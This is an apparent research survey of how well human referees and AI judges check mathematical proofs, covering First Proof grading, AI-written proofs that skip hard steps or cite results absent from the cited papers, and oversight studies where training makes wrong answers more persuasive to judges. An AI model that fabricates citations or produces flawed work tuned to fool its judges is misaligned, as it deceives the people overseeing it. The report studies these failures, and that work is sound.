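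A much higher figure has circulated since 1972, when Philip Davis wrote that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had once told him, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. This is an anecdote rather than an estimate, since the remark was not based on a count and did not define a flaw. MathArena reported major or minor errors in 36% of the papers it checked, but that does not confirm the remark, because those papers were preprints and most of the errors were easy to repair.

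### Whether later use catches what referees miss

Mathematicians often reply that refereeing is only the first check, because others re-examine important results later. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study said that mistakes are usually found when someone, often the author, uses a result or tries to prove it another way. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires this later scrutiny for its million-dollar prizes, which go only to solutions that have been in print for at least two years and have won general acceptance.

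Having several experts check a proof should work better than having one person read it many times. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that experts check a proof in different ways, depending on their knowledge and preferences, so each new expert's check makes a remaining error less likely. This would explain why many mathematicians wait for several such checks before they rely on a proof.

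But mathematicians can use a theorem without checking its proof, and Geist and colleagues observe that many take results from the literature as black boxes. They quote Thomas Hales on a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren. Referees could not completely certify Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture. He wrote that he would feel fortunate if he could work through Almgren's proof in a year, yet the theorem is fundamental to its field. Someone who cites such a theorem without checking its proof will notice an error only if it leads to a result that looks wrong, which will never happen if the theorem is true and only its proof is flawed.

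Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely publish corrections and that experts often know about mistakes that nobody has written down. One editor in Greiffenhagen's study could not get anyone to comment on a paper, and learned only at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but had not found the error. An outsider reading the paper would not have known about those doubts.

The reply also depends on having enough readers. According to *K2-Horizon*, arXiv received 284,486 new papers in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, and submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total will be about double the 2022 total. These figures cover all arXiv subjects, and mathematics may have grown at a different rate. Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees already thought there were too many papers for the available referees.

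AI is probably contributing to the growth. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained a detector of AI-written mathematics and applied it to arXiv papers. It classified 17.6% of proof passages in mathematics papers from August 2026 as AI-generated, compared with essentially none before 2023. The authors may have worked out some of those proofs themselves and used AI only to write them up.

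A simple calculation shows what happens if the number of papers doubles but the number of careful readings stays the same. Suppose that readings fall on papers at random, each paper gets r of them on average, and each reading has a probability d of catching a given error. Then

share of errors that survive = e^(−rd)

With two readings per paper and a 50% chance of catching an error in each, readers miss 37% of errors. With one reading per paper, they miss 61%.

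Readers concentrate on important papers, which may still get as much attention as before. The reply is therefore strongest for famous results, and it is mainly ordinary papers that lose attention. Some of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said their colleagues think an error in a paper that nobody reads does not matter. That is true only if nobody cites the paper without reading it or uses it to train or test an AI system.

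AI checks could make up for the shortage of readers. Between MathArena's two groups of papers, the share with a major error fell from 6% to 1.5%. The second figure represents only two papers with major errors, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. But the share with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%, which is hard to explain by chance. Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected the errors it found.

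Another possible reason he gives is that more of the recent papers contain AI-written arguments, and a model may be worse at spotting errors in those. In that case, part of the apparent improvement would come from errors the model missed. Researchers could test this by planting similar errors in human-written and AI-written proofs and comparing how many the model finds in each.

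## Expert grading of research-level proofs written by AI

The best record of experts grading AI-written research proofs comes from First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians. They collect problems that colleagues have solved in their own work but not yet published and give them to AI systems. In 2026 they ran three batches of ten problems and changed the grading each time.

The judges have an easier task than a referee facing a new theorem, because somebody has already solved each problem in a few pages. They still have to follow the AI system's argument, which may not resemble the known solution.

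### February: ten problems and no referees

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published a first batch of ten problems, invited anyone to solve them and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. They set no grading scheme. They concluded that a human expert had to assess each solution, because a problem might have several valid proofs or counterexamples and graders therefore couldn't rely on matching a solution to the author's.

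First Proof gave no one the job of grading the solutions. Participants discussed them on a message board, and the organisers soon found that some were "nearly impossible to vet" for correctness, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. A lack of objections on a message board can mean that a proof is right or that nobody has finished reading it. Because First Proof issued no verdicts, it had no official record to correct if opinion about a solution changed.

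The organisers could not always tell how much of the work an AI system had done alone. In a statement quoted in the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI said it had sometimes suggested that its model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Such help affects which proofs the judge sees, though it does not make a proof less valid. If people pick the most promising of many attempts, any flawed proofs they select will tend to be persuasive.

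### June: thirty referees and four verdicts

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams: ProofCouncil (mainly ETH Zurich and Aarhus), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). A harness is a program that calls publicly available models many times to work on one problem. ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical failure, which left 39 solutions to grade.

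The organisers, acting as editors, replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They recruited three specialists for each problem, 30 in all, and gave each solution to two or three of them, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days. Each must have read about three solutions, which would leave roughly five hours per solution if they worked eight-hour days. Solutions were at most 12 pages long.

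The referees' reports often compare an AI proof with the author's solution. One referee had apparently written the problem. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem based on his earlier paper, and a referee complained that one solution to it cited other papers but not "mine".

The referees gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four verdicts. The editors then settled on a single verdict for each solution.

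| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. When some referees asked where that line was, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knows the area correcting the error or gap. The solution needed minor revisions if the referee would trust that correction without seeing it, and major revisions if the referee would want to check it.

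ChatGPT's solution to Schwartz's problem, for example, passed even though it credited a result to a paper that proves only a weaker version. Another paper contains the full result, so the author would only have to change the reference. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about von Neumann algebras followed a correct approach but failed, and one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair it.

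The test is easy to apply, but it measures the referee's confidence. A specialist who immediately sees how to fill a gap will pass a proof that a less experienced referee fails. A referee who wrongly assumes that the gap is routine will also pass the proof, and nobody will then check whether the gap can be filled.

A solution could also pass even if a journal would not publish it. The editors told referees that a comprehensible, correct proof should get at least minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's solution to Schwartz's problem passed even though it copied parts of his paper almost line by line, including the labels, without citing the paper. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected this solution immediately.

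A pass also didn't always mean that the problem was fully solved. One problem was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted random sums always holds. The mathematicians who contributed it had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that proving it for all p up to 1/3 might be as hard as settling a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

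This leaves most values below 1/3 undecided, but all three referees recommended minor revisions. Momus also proved the case p = 1/k, using a known argument without crediting it. It then wrongly conjectured that only those values and 0 work. Both of its referees recommended rejection. The referees had to decide how complete an answer had to be, as well as whether the reasoning was valid.

### How often the June referees disagreed

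The editors' summaries give the referees' separate recommendations for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees made the same recommendation for 22 of these and disagreed on the other two.

In one case, two referees disagreed only mildly about ProofCouncil's solution to a problem in computability theory. Both found the mathematics correct. One called the solution essentially flawless, although it contained a summary of the strategy that was "at best misleading". The other wanted minor revisions to the wording.

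The other split concerned ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence. The problem was to determine whether a symmetry of a matroid extends to a larger collection of geometric objects built from it. At the crucial point, the solution relied on a supposedly known fact and cited two papers for it, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant.

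The referees agreed that the fact is not in the literature, that it is probably true and that proving it would take substantial work. They spent a long time trying to prove it and came up with some ideas. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it. If the referees' ideas worked, the strategy was sound and somebody could complete the proof, but otherwise there was no clear way to save it.

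The referees here were trying to predict whether unfinished mathematics would work out, which is why it is difficult to judge whether a proof is corrigible. Nobody had overlooked anything, and the referees do not seem to have had different standards of rigour. More time might have settled the matter, but only if they had finished the proof themselves.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) later turned the June reports into FirstProofGradingBench, a test for automated proof checkers. It dropped all the solutions from one error-prone system, then kept only those on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The small number is not evidence of much more disagreement, because the first step removed solutions whether or not the referees agreed on them.

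Barkallah and colleagues counted referees as agreeing only if all of them called a proof essentially flawless or all of them called for major revisions. "Major revisions" must have included rejections, since the editors gave only three solutions a verdict of exactly "major revisions". A proof for which every referee recommended minor revisions did not count as agreement, so 16 out of 29 is not the overall agreement rate.

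The dropped system was almost certainly Momus, because the editors rejected nine of its ten solutions. The numbers for the other three systems are consistent with each other under that assumption.

| Editors' verdict | Solutions from the other three systems | Kept in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 | 3 |
| Minor revisions | 11 | 0 |
| Major revisions or reject | 13 | 13 |

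Every referee must therefore have failed all 13 solutions that the editors failed. At least one referee gave a lower verdict on two of the five flawless solutions. With the two splits in the editors' summaries, this makes at least four disagreements among 39 solutions.

The editors describe no case in which one referee passed a solution and another failed it. This is much better agreement than in most of the studies of easier proofs, but the sample was only 39 solutions. If referees split in this way on 7% of such solutions, a sample of 39 would still have about a 6% chance of containing no splits.

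Some features of the June batch also made agreement easier. The referees worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification. Many of the failures were also obvious. Of the 22 failed solutions, five included an admission that they were incomplete, and two more were attempted proofs of the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

Neither the referees' agreement nor FirstProofGradingBench reveals errors that all the referees missed. Barkallah and colleagues had a model merge the referees' comments into a list of 24 errors, which they treat as complete. Their best checker found 66% of the listed errors in a single run, and 77% of its objections matched an error on the list. They counted the rest as false alarms, but some may point to real errors that the referees missed or didn't mention because they had already found enough to fail the proof.

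### Agreeing on the answer but not on the logic

IMProofBench, another set of research-level problems, has a more direct check of grading reliability. The check covers 18 questions and includes 144 comparisons between two people's grades for the same answer.

| What the graders judged | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Overall mark from 0 to 3 | 56.2% |
| Whether the end result was right | 93.7% |
| Whether the answer contained faulty logic | 66.7% |

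Kappa for the overall mark was 0.40. If this is ordinary Cohen's kappa, graders would have agreed about 27% of the time by chance, close to the 25% expected when four marks are equally common. The low kappa therefore doesn't result from graders giving nearly every answer the same mark.

The difference between the last two rows matters more. Graders can often check an end result against a known answer, but they have to evaluate the logic themselves. They disagreed about whether the logic was faulty in a third of comparisons. If each answer either contained faulty logic or didn't, their average error rate on that question was at least 17%. Some of the disagreement probably came from gaps that one grader considered faulty logic and another considered harmless.

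The sample is also less informative than 144 comparisons might suggest, because each question averaged eight of them, so a single confusing question could have produced several disagreements.

These figures suggest some caution about the June results. Several of First Proof's problems asked for a yes or no, so referees could fail a solution with the wrong answer even if they would have disagreed about its logic. But First Proof's referees only had to decide whether somebody could easily repair a small gap, which specialists may find easier to agree on than whether the gap counts as faulty logic.

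### Routine steps in detail, the hard step in a sentence

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that in the June solutions, the AI systems repeatedly handled routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. At those steps, they sometimes wrote that a claim follows from "standard arguments", or cited papers that do not contain it.

All the referees rejected ChatGPT's solution to the matroid problem, although it was generally clear. The solution covered easy material at length, then covered the most important step in one vague paragraph that cited well-known works unrelated to the claim.

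To solve a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to what it had to prove and deduced the result in a few lines. It attributed the theorem to a real paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such statement, as all three referees noticed.

On the problem about weighted random sums, both ChatGPT and Moonshot relied on two lemmas that they credited to published work, but the sources do not appear to contain either lemma. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to one of Moonshot's. They also noted that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would settle an open conjecture, so ChatGPT should not have cited it as a known result without comment.

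The least conspicuous error was in ChatGPT's solution to a problem about a randomly evolving system. The solution had to show that the system has at most one invariant distribution, meaning a distribution that stays the same as the system evolves. The proof needed a property, described in the solution as the "key point", to hold at every point. For this it misquoted a theorem that gives the property only at almost every point, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

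The AI systems justified steps that no mathematician would question. For example, Moonshot's solution to a combinatorics problem included a justification for (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

This pattern undermines the way referees usually read. Greiffenhagen's editors said that referees concentrate on the difficult steps and become suspicious when a proof suddenly gives less detail. A citation can hide such a drop, because a short step with a reference looks like a result somebody else has proved. To catch the problem, the judge has to know where the difficulty lies or check the proof's version of the result against the exact statement in the cited paper.

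Extra routine detail also makes spot checks less effective. If one step of a 50-step proof is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 20% chance of checking the false one. If the writer adds another 50 correct but trivial steps, that chance falls to 10%.

The June referees were well placed to avoid this mistake because they were specialists, they knew of a correct solution, and some had probably seen several systems fail at the same point. Someone judging a single AI proof of an unsolved problem may be a specialist but lacks the other two advantages.

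Good writing was not a reliable guide to correctness either. The referees rejected ChatGPT's readable solution to the matroid problem, but they found no mathematical errors in Moonshot's solution to a problem about lattices, although one referee called that solution "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another Moonshot solution, in topology, used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees decided that it referred to a condition in the problem statement, and on that reading the proof was correct. A less patient judge might have rejected the proof because it was obscure, and judges can also accept a flawed proof because it reads well.

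### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

In June, an AI system that submitted a wrong proof failed the problem, just as it would have if it had submitted nothing. Wrong proofs could take up a lot of the referees' time, as the long discussion of the matroid problem showed. First Proof (2026) explains in its announcement of the results that the organisers introduced negative marks for the third batch to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one.

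According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 experts again reviewed the solutions double blind, but this time scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Separate scores avoid an ambiguity in the June verdicts, where "minor revisions" could mean a mathematical error, a missing citation or both.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that two or three referees score each solution on a correctness scale from −1 to 1. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), a blank answer scores 0, and so does a partial solution acknowledged as partial. A wrong proof presented as complete can score below 0, and the score takes into account the burden it places on the reader. A solution counts as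 correct if its average score is at least 0.5.

The penalty changes when it is worth answering. Suppose a system believes that its proof has a probability q of being right, a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −w. Then

expected score = q − (1 − q)w

The expected score is positive only if q, the chance that the proof is right, is greater than w / (1 + w), where w is the penalty for a wrong proof. If a wrong proof scores −1, the system should answer only when it estimates that its proof is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong proof scores −0.5, the chance of being right needs to be above one in three. With no penalty, the system should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. The scheme can only work well if the system can estimate that chance realistically.

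Anthropic's harness, Siege, submitted nothing for some of the problems. The penalty was meant to encourage this, but a blank answer can also have a technical cause, as ProofCouncil's did in June.

Penalising the reading burden makes sense if the aim is to protect referees. An obvious mistake on the first page wastes a few minutes, while one hidden in a long argument can waste days. But a negative score then reflects both how wrong a proof is and how much trouble it caused the referee. Two referees may agree about the error and still give different scores because one found it sooner.

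Averaging referees' scores can give odd results near the pass mark. If two referees gave a proof 1 and 0, it would average 0.5 and count as correct, although one of them had rated it no higher than a blank page. If three referees gave 1, 1 and −1, the proof would average 0.33 and fail, although two had given it full marks. Failing it would be useful if the third referee had found an error that the others missed, but harmful if that referee had misunderstood the proof. The average doesn't show which happened, so in such cases the referees' reports matter more than the score.

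ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model used without a harness, solved seven. Every problem had at least one correct solution. Separate scores for citations and exposition showed weaknesses that a single verdict would have hidden. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

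First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. Both probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the problems and the pass mark were different. The comparison also seems to credit ProofCouncil with seven problems in June, although it passed only six. The seventh is presumably the one it never answered because of the technical failure, a problem that Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have solved. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported the best June result as "six or seven".

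### Results that outrun the referees

Other researchers have since used First Proof's problems without its referees. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested their own harness, Ansatz, on the June batch and recorded a pass on all ten problems. An AI verifier accepted full solutions to nine of them, and the researchers counted a partial answer to the tenth, on weighted random sums, as a pass.

The ten passes include the metric geometry problem, on which the June referees rejected all four solutions. Ansatz may well have solved it, but an AI verifier's acceptance is not equivalent to a pass from two or three specialists, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from expert validation. An earlier solution to this problem cited a theorem that does not exist, so it would be useful to know whether the verifier looked up the cited sources.

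Outside benchmarks, AI proofs can appear before any independent expert has graded them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. They consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. 42% of the results came with a proof checked by computer in Lean.

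The 17 problems are 4.6% of the release. This is a minimum, because readers had only a few days to examine the proofs and probably started with the most interesting results. The share is likely higher among the proofs that no computer had checked.

In June, 30 First Proof referees spent two days grading 39 solutions, or about 1.5 days of expert time per solution. At that rate, grading 372 results would take about 570 days of expert time. The actual total would probably be higher, since First Proof limits solutions to 12 pages and uses problems that somebody has already solved.

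## Judging reasoning the judge could not have produced

An AI system may offer a proof of a result that nobody has proved before and that its judge could not have proved. The judge then has to recognise that the argument is correct, or find a mistake in it, without being able to produce it. Philosophers of mathematics disagreed about how hard this is long before AI systems wrote proofs, and many plans for supervising these systems depend on the answer.

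### Whether checking is easier than finding

The philosopher W. V. Quine held that a mathematician needs insight and good fortune to find a proof, but that other mathematicians can check it afterwards. Imre Lakatos disagreed. In a passage Greiffenhagen quotes, Lakatos argued that checking an ordinary proof is often delicate, and that finding a mistake takes "as much insight and luck" as finding a proof and can take decades or even centuries.

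AI researchers mostly start from Quine's view. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that many methods of scalable oversight share the hypothesis that telling good answers from bad ones (discrimination) is easier than producing them (generation). If discrimination were just as hard, a weaker judge would have little hope of supervising a stronger system.

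Quine's view fits a proof that spells out every step. If each line follows from earlier ones by a rule the judge knows, checking takes patience but no insight, and a computer can do it. Lakatos's view fits a proof with gaps. The judge has to prove each missing step, so the more the writer leaves out, the more checking resembles finding the proof.

The size of a gap also depends on who left it. Greiffenhagen quotes the mathematician Boas as saying that a step is obvious if his colleague Bohnenblust calls it obvious, takes half an hour to work out if Bochner does, and takes a genius three months to prove if von Neumann does. An AI system that is much better at mathematics than its judge may leave gaps like von Neumann's even if its training did not encourage it to hide anything.

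A judge can accept a missing step by proving it or reject it by finding a counterexample. A judge who finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, like First Proof's referees on the matroid problem, has learned little, because the step may be false or just hard to prove.

Checking a proof can take much less time than finding it, even when the proof has gaps. Andrew Wiles worked for years on Fermat's last theorem, while two referees took a summer to understand his proof, according to a history by Singh that Greiffenhagen cites. But the referees could ask Wiles questions, so they did not have to fill the gaps alone.

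Lakatos was writing about finding a mistake, and confirming one that somebody else has found is usually easier. Castillo-Ramirez, for example, verified AI-generated objections to published papers in minutes. A judge who could have found neither a proof nor its flaw may be able to confirm the flaw once somebody points to the right line.

### What error rates imply about accepted proofs

Even if checking a proof is easier than finding one, judges sometimes accept flawed proofs. The chance that an accepted proof is correct depends on p, the share of incoming proofs that are correct, and on S and F, the shares of correct and flawed proofs that the judge accepts.

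Suppose 1,000 proofs arrive, with p = 0.3, S = 0.9 and F = 0.2. The judge accepts 270 of the 300 correct proofs and 140 of the 700 flawed ones. Of the 410 accepted proofs, 270 are correct, or about 66%. In general, the judge accepts a share pS of all proofs rightly and a share (1 − p)F wrongly. Dividing the first share by the second gives

odds that an accepted proof is correct = (p / (1 − p)) × (S / F)

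Here the odds that a proof is correct start at 3 to 7, and an acceptance multiplies them by 4.5. Accepting more of the correct proofs would hardly help, since even S = 1 raises the share of accepted proofs that are correct only from 66% to 68%. Raising that share to 95% with S unchanged would require cutting F from 20% to about 2%. A judge who wants acceptances to be reliable should therefore put most of the effort into catching flaws.

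An AI system can also try again after a rejection. If it submits n flawed proofs of the same claim, and the judge's verdicts are independent, the judge rejects all of them with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. So

chance that at least one flawed proof passes = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

For F = 0.05 and n = 20 this is about 0.64.

| F | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.99 | more than 0.99 |
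| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

To keep the risk below 5% over 20 attempts, the judge would need an F of about 0.25%. None of the evidence on human grading suggests that experts are that reliable.

The formula also applies to a perfectly consistent judge who always misses the same 5% of flaws, provided each attempt contains a different flaw, chosen at random. If all 20 attempts repeat one flaw, that judge catches all of them or none, so the risk stays at 5%.

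Retrying does the most damage on problems the system cannot solve. Suppose it has a 60% chance of a correct proof on each attempt at half of its problems, and no chance at the other half. Overall p is still 0.3, so with one attempt per problem and the same judge as before, 66% of accepted proofs are correct. If the system instead tries up to 20 times and stops at the first acceptance, the judge accepts a proof for nearly every problem, including the half the system cannot solve, and only 44% of the accepted proofs are correct. Anyone who relies on a verdict therefore needs to know how many earlier attempts the judge rejected.

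### Why training selects for errors the judge misses

Training can have a stronger effect than retrying, because it changes which proofs the system tends to write. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that received a high reward more likely and others less likely. If the reward is a judge's verdict, a flawed proof that fools the judge gets the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose a judge who accepts every correct proof grades 1,000 proofs from an untrained system. Of these, 300 are correct, 630 have flaws of kinds the judge always catches, and 70 have flaws of kinds the judge always misses. F, the share of flawed proofs the judge accepts, is therefore 10%. If training eliminates everything the judge rejects and leaves the rest in proportion, 300 of every 370 proofs will be correct. The share of correct proofs rises from 30% to 81%, but F rises from 10% to 100% because the only flaws left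 are those the judge misses. The judge now accepts every proof, so the verdict no longer distinguishes correct proofs from flawed ones.

An error rate measured before training may greatly understate the rate afterwards. Further training could raise or lower the share of correct proofs, depending on whether correct proofs or persuasive false ones are easier for the system to produce. On problems the system can't solve, only persuasive false proofs can earn reward.

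### Human judges and feedback training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on human ratings or an automatic imitation of them. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could tell when evaluators were wrong.

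The reading task used two automatic reward models. One imitated human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other imitated general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule mimicked the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per reading question, and ten students had ten minutes per program. The false acceptance rates below cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

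| Task and reward | False acceptance, before | False acceptance, after | All wrong verdicts, before | All wrong verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. Nine of the ten evaluators did worse on programs from the trained model, though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs from the trained model were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first one. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing.

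In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems in the code behind this result, which for a time had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. During training, the software cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. By their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passage. When the researchers ran the original code, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

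Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, the model did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy, which it had done in the original experiment, so that effect seems fragile. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings, but they found that the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

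*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that such truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

After the critique, the experiment is only weak evidence about well-run training. It still supports a narrower finding, that wrong answers became more persuasive when the reward could not distinguish them from right ones. This finding is relevant to proofs because a judge who cannot follow the crucial step, much like a reward model that was not given the passage, can reward an argument only for sounding right.

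### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues studied a different risk, that correct reasoning becomes too hard to follow. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and at first rewarded only correct final answers. The models solved more problems, but their solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

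This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' other finding that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often than models trained on the flawed rewards. But Wen and colleagues counted wrong answers that people accepted, while the contractors' accuracy also fell when they rejected correct solutions. Unintelligible solutions may mostly cause that second kind of error.

Kirchner and colleagues set up a game to keep a large model's solutions readable. The large model is the prover, and a much smaller model is the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover then trains in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. A new verifier trains on the resulting solutions, and the cycle repeats.

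The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution that any similar prover could write. The second requirement, called soundness, is much stricter than a low F, because F is an average over the proofs a judge happens to see. Soundness also covers the most deceptive proofs a system could produce, which training against a judge tends to find.

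By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the untrained model's, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than that model. It solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, but this finding came from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

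The project also produced cleaner evidence of selection than the reading experiment did. The researchers trained new provers solely to get high scores from a fixed verifier, whether or not their solutions were correct. They counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of solutions were correct. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round of the game. Verifiers ten times larger withstood every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps allowed.

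A judge much weaker than the solver can become harder to fool by practising on deliberately deceptive solutions. Setting up that practice requires knowing which solutions are wrong. The researchers knew this for grade-school problems because they had the answers, but nobody has the answer to an unsolved research problem.

### Weaker judges overseeing stronger solvers

A later study by Engels and colleagues (2025) used four oversight games, including debate and finding a backdoor in code, to measure how judges cope as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate did best for a given gap in skill, but that oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

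Elasky and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge saw the problem and the full answer, as someone grading a proof does. In the basic version, called consultancy, the solver also argued for its answer. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model critiqued the answer and could agree or disagree with it.

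The table gives the share of problems each model could solve alone. The last column shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers.

| Solver and judge | Task | Solver alone | Judge alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
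| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained as much from the critic as a judge that could solve most of the problems it was given. It could check answers that it could not find itself. This supports Quine's side, at least for tasks where a judge can test an answer against examples. A judge can run fewer tests of that kind on a proof.

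Consultancy, in which the solver defends its own answer, made judges more likely to agree with the solver whether or not the answer was right. An author's defence of its own work may therefore be a poor substitute for checking, so judges have reason to be cautious when they ask an AI system to explain a doubtful step. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it reduced false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left false rejection roughly unchanged.

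In the two pairings where the critic did not help, it was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also verified much less after a critic's input, and tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The gain for the larger Qwen models also halved with simpler instructions.

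### Rejecting correct work

Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejection only withholds a reward. This is reasonable when a judge misreads a single answer, but less convincing when the expert's own solution is wrong, because the grader then both rejects correct answers and rewards any answer that repeats the expert's mistake.

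Experts do make such mistakes, even on problems they set themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less without AI. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, so they could reuse their own code while anyone else had to reconstruct the method. Each problem had a definite answer, usually a number, that was hard to guess.

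OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the expected answer to 49 of the 50 questions. At first it seemed to have missed several more, but when the researchers consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model. They also found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so they widened the answer key to accept the models' choices.

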